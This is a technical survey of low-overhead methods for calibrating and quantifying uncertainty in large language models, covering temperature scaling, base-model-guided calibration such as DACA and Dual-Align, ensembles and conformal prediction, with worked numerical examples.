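# Low-overhead methods for robustness, uncertainty and explanation in large pretrained models

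## What the methods add and what they cost

A large pretrained model is a neural network that a developer trains once, at great expense, on a broad mass of text or images, and that many other people then adapt or use over the internet. Low-overhead methods for robustness, uncertainty and explanation are additions that leave most of the model unchanged. Some attach a usable confidence score to each answer. Others keep accuracy from dropping on unfamiliar data, or identify which parts of an input an output depended on. Many are post hoc, meaning that a team applies them after training without changing the original weights.

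Teams that use these methods usually have a trained model and a working service, such as one that answers pharmacists' questions about drug interactions. The team wants to know which answers to distrust and wants the service to stay reliable when new kinds of questions arrive. Somebody will also eventually ask why the model gave a particular answer. The team can't retrain the model, because the run would cost too much or because another company owns the weights. A good test score doesn't meet any of these needs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them has low confidence on the 10% it gets wrong.

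### Where a confidence score comes from

A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function turns these scores z into probabilities that sum to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. A language model repeats this for every token (a word or a piece of one), with its whole vocabulary as the options, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities. Long answers therefore get tiny probabilities even when they are good, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. The result still applies to only one wording of an answer that could be phrased in many ways. The alternative is to prompt the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, which can differ greatly from the score based on token probabilities.

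How far to trust either depends on how the model was trained. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. Post-training then tunes the base model with examples, human preferences or rewards until it behaves as an assistant. Base models tend to give probabilities on multiple-choice questions that roughly match their accuracy, and post-training tends to inflate those probabilities. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured an average gap of 23.68 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, a post-trained Google model, across the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. One likely cause is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers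 rarely report the gap. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Teams with access to a model's weights often tune it further with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The original weight matrix stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full tuning changes 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter has 131,072, under 1% as many. The adapter's small size also makes it convenient for statistical methods that would be infeasible on the full network.

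### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are correct. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the number of answers nₘ that the bin holds:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

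Expected calibration error (ECE) varies somewhat with the choice of bins. A more serious weakness is that a model can have an ECE of zero if it reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

Two older measures do not allow that trick. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, averaged over examples. A probability of 0.5 on the true outcome gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident errors dominate the average. Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best score on average.

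Ranking ability is a different property. It is how well the score places right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. AUROC measures it, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Selective prediction, which means answering only when confidence is high enough and otherwise abstaining or passing the case to a person, depends on ranking ability.

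Ten questions are enough to pull the two properties apart. Suppose models A and B each get seven right.

- Model A attaches 0.70 to every answer. Confidence and accuracy match exactly, so its ECE is 0. But every right answer ties with every wrong one, its AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold can sift out the errors.
- Model B attaches 0.99 to its seven right answers and 0.85 to its three wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.26, which is dreadful.

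With the rule "answer only above 0.9", model B gives seven answers, all correct, and defers the other three. Model A can only answer all ten or none. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.210 for A and 0.217 for B, so a single summary number can hide this difference. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, the Brier score breaks down into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. B's penalty for miscalibration (0.217) nearly cancels its credit for separating correct answers from wrong ones (0.210).

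B is easier to repair than A. With some labelled answers, a team can fit a curve that moves B's 0.85 scores towards 0 and keeps its 0.99 scores near 1, which makes B excellent. Rescaling can't separate A's scores, because they are all equal. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) flags A's combination as a degenerate case and reports both measures for that reason.

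In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected 1,953 answers to held-out benchmark questions from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.299 and an AUROC of 0.610. Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, reduced the ECE to 0.034 but did not change the AUROC. A separate model trained to judge the answers had an AUROC of 0.863 and an ECE of 0.107. A team that compared only ECE would choose the rescaled confidence scores, even though the separate model is much better at detecting errors.

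Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC the less useful measure for deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. That is true when someone reads the score or multiplies it by how serious a mistake would be. But ranking matters more for deciding which cases go to a human, and unlike calibration, it can't be restored afterwards with a few labels.

### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of unfamiliar data

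Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data themselves, so a better model could not remove it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the question "What is the capital of this country?", which has no answer unless the reader knows which country is meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, such as the side effects of an obscure drug, and more data or capacity could reduce it. Looking up documents helps with the drug question but not with the question about the unnamed country.

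For language models, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the split an exact form, writing the average NLL of a model's next-token predictions as the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the next token given the context, which is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the model's, a measure of how far apart they are. For a calibrated model, this second term is the epistemic uncertainty, and it can still be large. Like model A but on a larger scale, a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but has learned very little.

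In practice, whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends on the modeller's choices. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as noise under one set of input features and as ignorance under a richer one. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, describes a chatbot that receives a vague request. The uncertainty is irreducible when the request arrives, but one follow-up question would remove it.

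Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tuned on and the data it is used on, takes several forms. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which treats robust generalisation as one part of reliability alongside uncertainty and adaptation, illustrates them with a model trained on photographs of dogs. A drawing of a dog is an example of covariate shift, because the input looks different but the correct label stays the same. A test set containing only terriers is an example of subpopulation shift. A coyote is an example of semantic shift, because none of the model's labels is correct.

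In all of these cases, nobody chose the new data to make the model fail, so average accuracy on a fair sample of it is a sensible measure. With adversarial inputs, someone has searched for a change that makes the model fail, often one that a person would barely notice, so the relevant measure is performance in the worst case within the attacker's reach. Good results on drawings and terriers are little evidence of that kind of robustness. Calibration on familiar data also does not by itself ensure calibration on unfamiliar data. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a model calibrated after training can still be confidently wrong under shift.

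### Six costs

Overhead is the extra training compute, response time, memory, labelled data, model access and engineering that a method requires on top of the existing pipeline. A method can require very little of five of these and still be impractical because it requires too much of the sixth.

Most post hoc methods need almost no training compute. Response time depends mainly on how many times an input has to run through the network. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how far they differ in meaning, takes 5 to 10 times the normal inference compute, according to Hayes and colleagues. In an agent, this factor applies at every step, so ten samples at each of 30 steps make 300 generations for one task. Memory use grows with every extra set of weights. BatchEnsemble limits this growth by keeping one shared matrix and giving each ensemble member two vectors that modify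 it. By the parameter count in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), five members add about 41,000 parameters to a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, while using five independent copies would add 67 million.

Someone has to label answers as right or wrong, and Luo and colleagues stress that this takes an expert for medical diagnosis or hard mathematics. Relatively few labels can be enough. When Hayes and colleagues applied their judging model to four open models absent from its training data, its ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30. Platt scaling with 100 labelled answers reduced it to between 0.07 and 0.08.

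Engineers cannot work around limits on model access. Some services return only text, some add log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities), and only those who hold the weights can read internal activations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities on request. Users report that some of the newest models no longer provide them. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's forum, a user reports getting no log-probabilities from those two models, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

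Even under constraints like these, agents built on commercial services have an alternative to prompting the model for its confidence. The judging model of Hayes and colleagues reads only the question and the answer, so it needs no access to the model that answered, but it does require a large collection of graded answers across 20 benchmarks. Matsnev's conclusion that prompting is the only option left is therefore a little too strong.

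Engineering effort is the hardest of the six to estimate. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), who maintain a software library of such methods, admit in *Torch-Uncertainty* that integrating the methods raises development costs considerably and that the modular parts are prone to compatibility bugs.

| Family of methods | Access to the model | Labels | Extra passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
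| Rescaling of confidence | Log-probabilities or stated confidence | Yes, a small set | 0 |
| Prediction sets and abstention rules | Any confidence score | Yes, a small set | 0 beyond those for the score |
| Stated confidence | Text only | No | 0, or 1 short one |
| Several sampled answers | Text; log-probabilities for some variants | No | About 4 to 9 |
| Probes (small classifiers on activations) | Internal activations | Yes | 0 |
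| Bayesian last layer or adapter | Weights | Yes, tuning data | 0 with a closed formula, otherwise one per sample |
| Ensembles with shared weights | Weights | Yes, training or tuning data | Up to M − 1 for M members, often in one batch |
| Weight averaging | Weights of several checkpoints or tuned copies | Yes, tuning data | 0 |
| Defences at the input | Often only control of the input | Usually no | 0 to thousands |
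| Explanations | Text for some, weights for others | Usually no | 1 to thousands |
| Deep ensemble of M models | The whole training pipeline | Yes, all training data | M − 1 |

Published comparisons sometimes classify the same method differently. Hayes and colleagues list semantic entropy as usable with text alone, while Liu and colleagues list it among methods that need access to the model's internals. Both can be right because one version of semantic entropy weights each sampled answer by its probability and another only counts answers.

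### The deep ensemble as the expensive reference

A deep ensemble consists of M copies of a model, each trained independently from different random starting weights. Every copy processes the input, and the ensemble averages their probabilities:

p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ)

Here θₘ stands for the weights of copy m. The copies settle into different solutions and make partly different mistakes, so averaging their predictions cancels some errors, and disagreement among them is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. According to *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025), training, storing and running M copies each take roughly M times the resources of a single model. Ensembles commonly use five copies, and adding more helps little.

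Gillis and Trappenberg describe the deep ensemble as the de facto gold standard, so it is a natural baseline for low-overhead methods. In a recent test by Lafage and colleagues, an ensemble of three ViT-B/16 image classifiers, each trained from scratch, modestly outperformed a single model. It raised accuracy from 80.67% to 82.19% and lowered NLL from 0.71 to 0.65. With errors limited to 5% of the answers given, the ensemble could classify 67.58% of the images, compared with 64.15% for one model. Its ECE was worse, at 0.03 compared with 0.01, until the team applied temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the ensemble's lead narrows when the single model is also properly calibrated. They recommend comparing methods at equal compute, because much of the advantage comes from using M times as much training compute for an ensemble of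 M models.

The M-fold increase in compute is only a rule of thumb. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) describes eight pretrained copies of TabICLv2, a model for tabular data. Pretraining all eight took about three times the GPU hours of the official recipe, because each run used fewer GPU hours than the original. The runs were done in parallel and finished in about 0.37 times the official recipe's wall-clock time. Each prediction still took eight times as much compute, and that overhead recurs for as long as the service runs.

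Even in the full reference ensemble, disagreement among the five members reflects only part of their epistemic loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the epistemic loss of an average member into two parts. The first is the amount by which pooling the members lowers the loss, and it grows with their disagreement. The second is the pooled prediction's loss above the unavoidable minimum, which disagreement does not measure. Because the members share an architecture and its limits, all five can make the same mistake with the same confidence.

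## Rescaling the model's confidence

The lowest-overhead way to correct an overconfident model is to fit a single number, called a temperature, once on saved outputs. The temperature changes the confidence attached to each answer but leaves the answers and the model's weights unchanged.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

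pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. Take a question with four options and logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. At T = 2 the logits become 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the top probability drops to 0.55. The first option still wins, because dividing by a positive number can't change which logit is largest. Accuracy therefore stays exactly the same. (Chatbot settings use the same formula under the same name to make sampled text more or less varied. Here T affects only the reported confidence.)

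Fitting T takes three steps:

1. Collect labelled questions that the model did not train on.
2. Run the model once on each and save the logits. Log-probabilities work equally well, since they differ from the logits only by a constant that the softmax cancels.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest average negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the correct answers.

Suppose the model produces the logits 3, 1, 0 and 0 on each of 100 questions. The first option is right on 55 of them, the second on 20, and one of the other two on the remaining 25. The NLL is 1.36 at T = 1 and 1.17 at T = 2. This second value of T is close to the best one, because the probabilities at T = 2 nearly match how often each option is right.

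Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that fitting takes under a minute on one A100 graphics card for a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At inference, the method adds one division per logit.

Vector scaling replaces the single multiplier with one for each option, and matrix scaling makes each new logit a mixture of all the old ones. Both can change the chosen answer, and both have more parameters, which makes overfitting more likely. In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the single multiplier with the vector and matrix forms inside their own rescaling method. They found that the larger forms often lowered accuracy, and kept the single multiplier.

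### Why post-training inflates confidence

Pretraining minimises NLL, which rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. For example, if a kind of context continues with A 60% of the time and B 40%, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6.

Now suppose a later training stage gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers A with probability p gets an average reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. The best policy is to answer A every time, so the model's probabilities no longer reflect that A is wrong in 40% of cases. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the base model, which slows this change but does not remove the incentive.

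The same reward ignores any confidence that the model states in words. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one with a correctness-only reward and two with alternatives to it. The correctness-only model stated an average confidence of 1.00 on questions that all three models got right and 0.98 on questions that all three got wrong.

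However, when Luo and colleagues measured calibration at successive training stages, most of the later damage appeared during preference tuning. Their 2025 paper on base models as calibrators, cited earlier, tested three published versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. The ECE was 14.85% after tuning on example answers. It rose to 25.12% after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and was 25.19% after a last stage with correctness rewards. The arithmetic above therefore describes an incentive but does not predict the result of a given training run. Preference data have a similar gap, though, because each pair records which answer was preferred but not how often answers of that kind are true.

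### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Labels are the main cost of temperature scaling, and a base model can replace them. If its probabilities roughly match its accuracy, they say about how often an answer is right without anyone checking. Luo and colleagues first tried the direct approach, which is to run both models on unlabelled questions and choose the T that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's:

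loss(T) = average over questions of Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ(T))

Here p is the base model's probabilities, and q(T) is the post-trained model's probabilities after its logits are divided by T. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising it is equivalent to fitting T with labels, except that the base model's probabilities replace the correct answers.

This direct version makes the model underconfident because of questions on which the two models disagree. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, while the post-trained model chooses B. The post-trained model gives B more than 0.5 at any T, so it can only get closer to 0.3 by raising T, which moves the probability down towards 0.5. Every such question therefore favours a higher T, and the same T applies to all questions.

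The target is also wrong on those questions, because the base model's 0.3 for B doesn't reflect anything the post-trained model may have learned since. If the models disagree on 20% of questions, and the post-trained model is right on 60% of those against 30% for the base model, matching the base model's confidence perfectly still leaves the post-trained model underconfident by 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points overall.

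The paper states as a general result that the best T for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the chosen option a probability below 1/k among k options. This is always true for two options but can fail with more. For example, with post-trained logits of 3, 2, 0 and 0 and base probabilities of 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.05, the best T is about 2.2. Fitting T on disagreements alone can still make it very large in practice, as the team found with Yi-1.5-9B-Chat.

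The remedy, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), leaves out of the loss any question on which the two models choose different answers. The temperature T then depends only on questions where both confidences refer to the same answer. Once T is fixed, the base model is no longer needed.

On MMLU, with a separate T for each subject, DACA reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.68% to 8.60%, compared with 9.75% for temperature scaling with labels. DACA was also slightly better on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but slightly worse on Yi-1.5-34B-Chat (9.47% against 8.59%). Asking the models to state their confidence gave much worse results, with an ECE of 25.46% for Gemma. The labelled fit used only each subject's small validation set, while unlabelled questions are usually plentiful in a running service, so these results don't show that labels add nothing.

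The base model can come from a different family than the model being calibrated. For GPT-4o on MedMCQA, the ECE fell from 21.23% to 6.99% with Gemma-3-12B as the base model, to 7.82% with Qwen2.5-7B and to 7.98% with Llama-3-8B. The reduction was larger when the base model's own calibration error was lower (4.42%, 6.99% and 9.45%, respectively). A team can therefore calibrate a large commercial model with a small open one if the service returns log-probabilities.

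For free-form answers, the team asked the model whether its own answer was correct, "yes" or "no", and rescaled the probability of "yes". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 30.96% to 5.24%.

DACA still assumes that the base model is calibrated on the questions where the two models agree, but a model can be calibrated over all questions without being calibrated on these. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, so the base model's confidence may be too low there. The fitted T is also untested on the questions where the models disagree.

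### Using the disagreements as well

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends DACA with Dual-Align, which keeps the questions on which the models disagree. Dual-Align uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's activations to get answer probabilities at that depth.

The team compared Llama-3.1-8B with its post-trained version layer by layer. When the two models gave the same answer, their probabilities differed little at any layer, and the post-trained model's final confidence was simply too high. When their answers differed, the probabilities stayed close through the early layers and then diverged sharply at one middle layer.

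Dual-Align finds, for each question, the layer where the gap between the models jumps most. From that layer onwards it takes the logit of the predicted answer at every layer, applies a softmax across the layers and computes the entropy of the result. The loss for the question is

(1 − w) · (divergence between final probabilities) + w · (difference in entropy)²

where w, between 0 and 1, is the size of the jump. A question on which the models split sharply therefore depends more on the entropy term. That term helps because dividing the logits by T moves the entropy smoothly between zero and its maximum, so a finite T can match the base model's value. The fit still produces only one number, and using it costs no more than ordinary temperature scaling.

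| Model, tested on MMLU | Unscaled ECE | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.81% | 7.81% | 2.87% | 1.53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.74% | 5.15% | 2.42% | 2.30% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.84% | 16.84% | 5.25% | 5.23% |

The gains over DACA are large, but labelled scaling remains the best of the four on every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy term alone gave 6.08% and matching the final probabilities on all questions gave 10.27%, so the combination seems to matter.

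The paper's explanation for it is less convincing. It interprets low entropy as a sign that the model settles on an answer early and rigidly, but a logit that stayed the same at every layer would give the highest possible entropy. Fitting also requires the internal activations of both models, so the method can't be used on GPT-4o, where DACA was useful.

### A different temperature for each input

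A fixed T applies the same rescaling to every question. But a model may be far too confident about obscure drugs while its confidence on common ones is about right, and no single T suits both. Adaptive methods compute the rescaling from each input.

The Evidential Transformation Network of Chun and colleagues rescales a model's confidence and is also meant to measure how much evidence lies behind a prediction. It turns the model's logits into the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. These parameters behave like counts. Counts of 8 and 2 give the first option the same probability as counts of 80 and 20, namely 0.8, but the larger counts indicate far more certainty about that value. The total of the parameters, α₀, is the amount of evidence.

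Ordinary training leaves that total arbitrary. Adding 100 to every logit has no effect on the softmax probabilities, so nothing in the usual loss fixes the logits' overall size. The method learns the size afterwards:

1. A small network reads the model's last hidden state and produces a distribution over positive multipliers A.
2. The method draws several values of A, multiplies the logits by each, and computes α = softplus(A·z) + b. Softplus is log(1 + eˣ), which keeps the counts positive, and b is a learned starting amount for each option.
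3. It averages the resulting probabilities.

With logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0 and b set to 1, raising the multiplier A from 1 to 5 increases the total from 9.7 to 25.4 and the top probability from 0.42 to 0.63. Because A is a single positive number, it doesn't change the order of the options within a question. Performance stopped improving at about ten draws, which add little computation because the large model runs only once. The method does need labels and access to the hidden state.

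The team tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, which they had tuned on two multiple-choice sets, RACE and OpenBookQA. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how well the scores rank the examples. For detecting correct answers, a random ranking would score about the model's accuracy, here near 89%. The network did slightly better than the tuned model's plain probabilities on this task, scoring 97.60 against 97.05 on RACE and 97.15 against 96.94 on OpenBookQA. The gain was also small for telling OpenBookQA questions from unfamiliar MMLU ones, at 91.70 against 89.83.

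The comparison with simpler rescaling is more informative. On ImageNet, a fixed temperature and an older adaptive one were slightly better than the network at detecting errors from the top probability, but about 17% and 10% worse, respectively, when the score was the total evidence. They were 21.5% and 25.5% worse at detecting unfamiliar images from the spread of the Dirichlet distribution. The network therefore helps mainly by adding a measure of evidence. The published comparisons do not include calibration error, so it is unclear whether the network would beat a fixed temperature at calibration, which is the purpose of temperature scaling.

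### Temperatures transfer poorly

A fitted temperature T reflects how overconfident the model is on one kind of question. To test what happens when the kind changes, Jin and colleagues fitted T twice for each of four post-trained models, once on multiple-choice questions like those in the test and once on Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 general instructions with responses. The test mixed questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and two science datasets.

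| Model | Unscaled ECE | T from similar questions | ECE | T from Alpaca | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8% | 2.18 | 2.2% | 0.53 | 25.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8% | 1.42 | 2.9% | 0.85 | 9.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2% | 1.98 | 5.9% | 1.48 | 6.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5% | 6.44 | 5.6% | 2.00 | 27.4% |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on all four models when the temperature was fitted on questions similar to the test questions. Temperatures fitted on Alpaca left two models worse calibrated than no scaling. For Llama, the fitted temperature was below 1, which sharpened the probabilities of a model that was already overconfident. The other two models still improved, OLMo by nearly as much as with the temperature fitted on similar questions.

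This is a harsh test, since Alpaca differs from an exam in format as well as subject. It doesn't show that a temperature fitted on cardiology questions would fail on oncology questions. Still, the fitted T can land on the wrong side of 1, which is a good reason to refit whenever the use changes. Label-free fitting is most useful here, because a team can collect unlabelled questions from the new domain and rerun DACA, as long as the base model is reasonably calibrated there.

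Jin and colleagues propose a different remedy, CALM, which changes the model itself. Training alternates between two linked optimization problems. The lower-level problem tunes an adapter on the frozen model to predict the training answers. The upper-level problem adjusts a scale and a shift for every token in the vocabulary to make predictions on held-out inputs less concentrated (higher in entropy). Linking the two problems is meant to stop the push towards uncertainty from ruining accuracy.

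When trained on Alpaca and tested on the exam questions, CALM lowered the ECE of all four models. Llama went from 17.8% to 10.5% and Mistral from 33.5% to 8.2%. Accuracy also fell considerably, from 66.80% to 64.45% for Llama and from 59.80% to 51.60% for Mistral. The results for these two models were unstable. Over three training runs, the ECE averaged 11.0% for Llama with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, and 14.9% for Mistral with a standard deviation of 12.1. Vicuna and OLMo varied by 0.2 points or less, but the transferred temperature did better than CALM on OLMo.

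CALM did somewhat better on free-form answers. The team trained it on one set of trivia questions and tested it on another, estimating confidence from how often sampled answers agreed in meaning. The average calibration error fell from 8.5% to 6.7%.

A CALM run takes about two hours and 38 GB of GPU memory, which is manageable. The larger drawback is that it produces a new model, which gives different answers and has to be tested again before release. Post hoc scaling avoids this, which is its main attraction. When matched questions are available, a one-minute temperature fit also gives Llama a much lower calibration error, 2.2% against 17.5% for CALM trained on the same kind of data.

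### Ranking stays almost as it was

The Qwen model that Luo and colleagues trained with correctness-only rewards shows what happens when the confidence itself carries little information. They tested it on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions on which it was right a little under 60% of the time. It stated confidences between 0.5 and 1.0. The team treated each stated confidence s as a choice between "correct" and "incorrect" and rescaled its log-odds:

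s′ = sigmoid((1/T) · log(s / (1 − s)))

The best T was about 47.9. At that setting, a stated confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.51, 0.99 becomes 0.52, and 1.0 becomes 0.62. The fit moved nearly all the confidences towards one half because the original values were so weakly related to whether the answers were right.

The team wanted a confidence threshold above which at least 75% of answers were correct. On the validation questions where the model stated a confidence of 1.0, it was right 66.6% of the time. Scaling lowered the confidence of these answers to 0.62, but they still had the highest scores because the formula preserves the order. No threshold could reach the target before or after scaling.

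Only one of the trained models, the one rewarded directly for ranking its answers well, met the target on the test questions. It did so by answering just 3.0% of them, with 78.9% accuracy. Its training took about 62 hours on four H100 graphics cards.

Temperature scaling also pulls the scores towards one half, an arbitrary target that happens to lie near this model's accuracy. If a model were right only 30% of the time and always stated 0.9, no temperature could bring its confidence below 0.5. Platt scaling adds a fitted constant to the log-odds, so it could lower the scores to 0.3.

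When questions have three or more options, changing the temperature can change their order by confidence. For example, at T = 1 a question with logits of 3.5, 0, 0 and 0 has higher confidence than one with logits of 2, 0, −8 and −8 (0.92 against 0.88). At T = 2 the order reverses (0.66 against 0.72), because flattening spreads probability over three other plausible options in the first question and mostly over one in the second. Such changes may improve or worsen the ranking, since the temperature is fitted to optimise likelihood, not ranking.

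In the DACA experiments, Luo and colleagues found that accuracy among answers above a fixed confidence threshold rose after scaling, at every threshold they tried. Lowering an overconfident model's scores leaves fewer answers above a threshold of, say, 0.9, and those that remain are likely to be the better ones. A team could get much the same effect by raising the threshold on the unscaled scores. To find out whether scaling has improved selective prediction, the team has to compare accuracy with and without scaling when the model answers the same share of questions.

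## Prediction sets and abstention with error guarantees

After rescaling a model's confidence, a team must still decide how much confidence is enough. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to set that threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen level on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, returns a set of options instead of a single answer. The team chooses an error rate α, and the set contains the correct option with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is the coverage. The method needs n labelled cases that the model did not train on, and treats the model itself as a black box:

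1. Choose a score that is high when an option fits badly. A common choice is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the option.
2. Compute the score of the correct option in each of the n cases, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, return every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

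With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A question with option probabilities of 0.55, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.12 gets a set of two options, while one with 0.96 on a single option gets a set of one.

If the calibration set is too small, the method has to return every option. With 8 cases and α = 0.1, for example, the required rank is 9, but there are only 8 scores. Avoiding this takes at least 9 cases for a 90% guarantee and at least 99 for a 99% guarantee.

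Once the threshold is set, each new case requires only a few comparisons. The score can also come from repeated samples or a probe on the model's activations, but both add overhead.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition.

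Take the scores of the correct options in all n + 1 cases, including the new one, and assume that no two are equal. By exchangeability, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. Its correct option passes the threshold exactly when that rank is k or lower. Therefore

P(correct option is in the set) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding up adds less than one to the rank, so coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a more general version. In the example with 99 cases, coverage is exactly 90%.

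This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. For example, a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gives every option a score of 0.75. The threshold is then 0.75, so every set contains all four options. The sets always include the correct answer, but they are useless because they rule nothing out.

The probability is also an average over possible draws of the calibration cases. The true coverage of a threshold set from any one draw of 99 cases can be above or below 90%, with a standard deviation across draws of about 3 percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

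### From options to free text

A written answer has no fixed list of alternatives. One solution is to sample several answers and return those that pass a confidence threshold, but sometimes none of the samples is right. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, treat this as a limit on the guarantees that a team can ask for. Their rule counts a miss for every calibration question whose set contains no correct answer, and it requires

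(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Some misses remain even if the set includes every sample. If 300 of 2,000 calibration questions have no correct sample, the left side can't fall below 301/2,001, or about 15%. A 90% guarantee is then impossible, but an 84% guarantee is not. (The paper's own formula for the minimum leaves out the added 1 in the numerator, so it is slightly too low.)

Li and colleagues tested this with 20 samples per question on five models and six datasets. Coverage generally fell short when the target error rate was below the minimum, and met the target otherwise. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, with diminishing returns.

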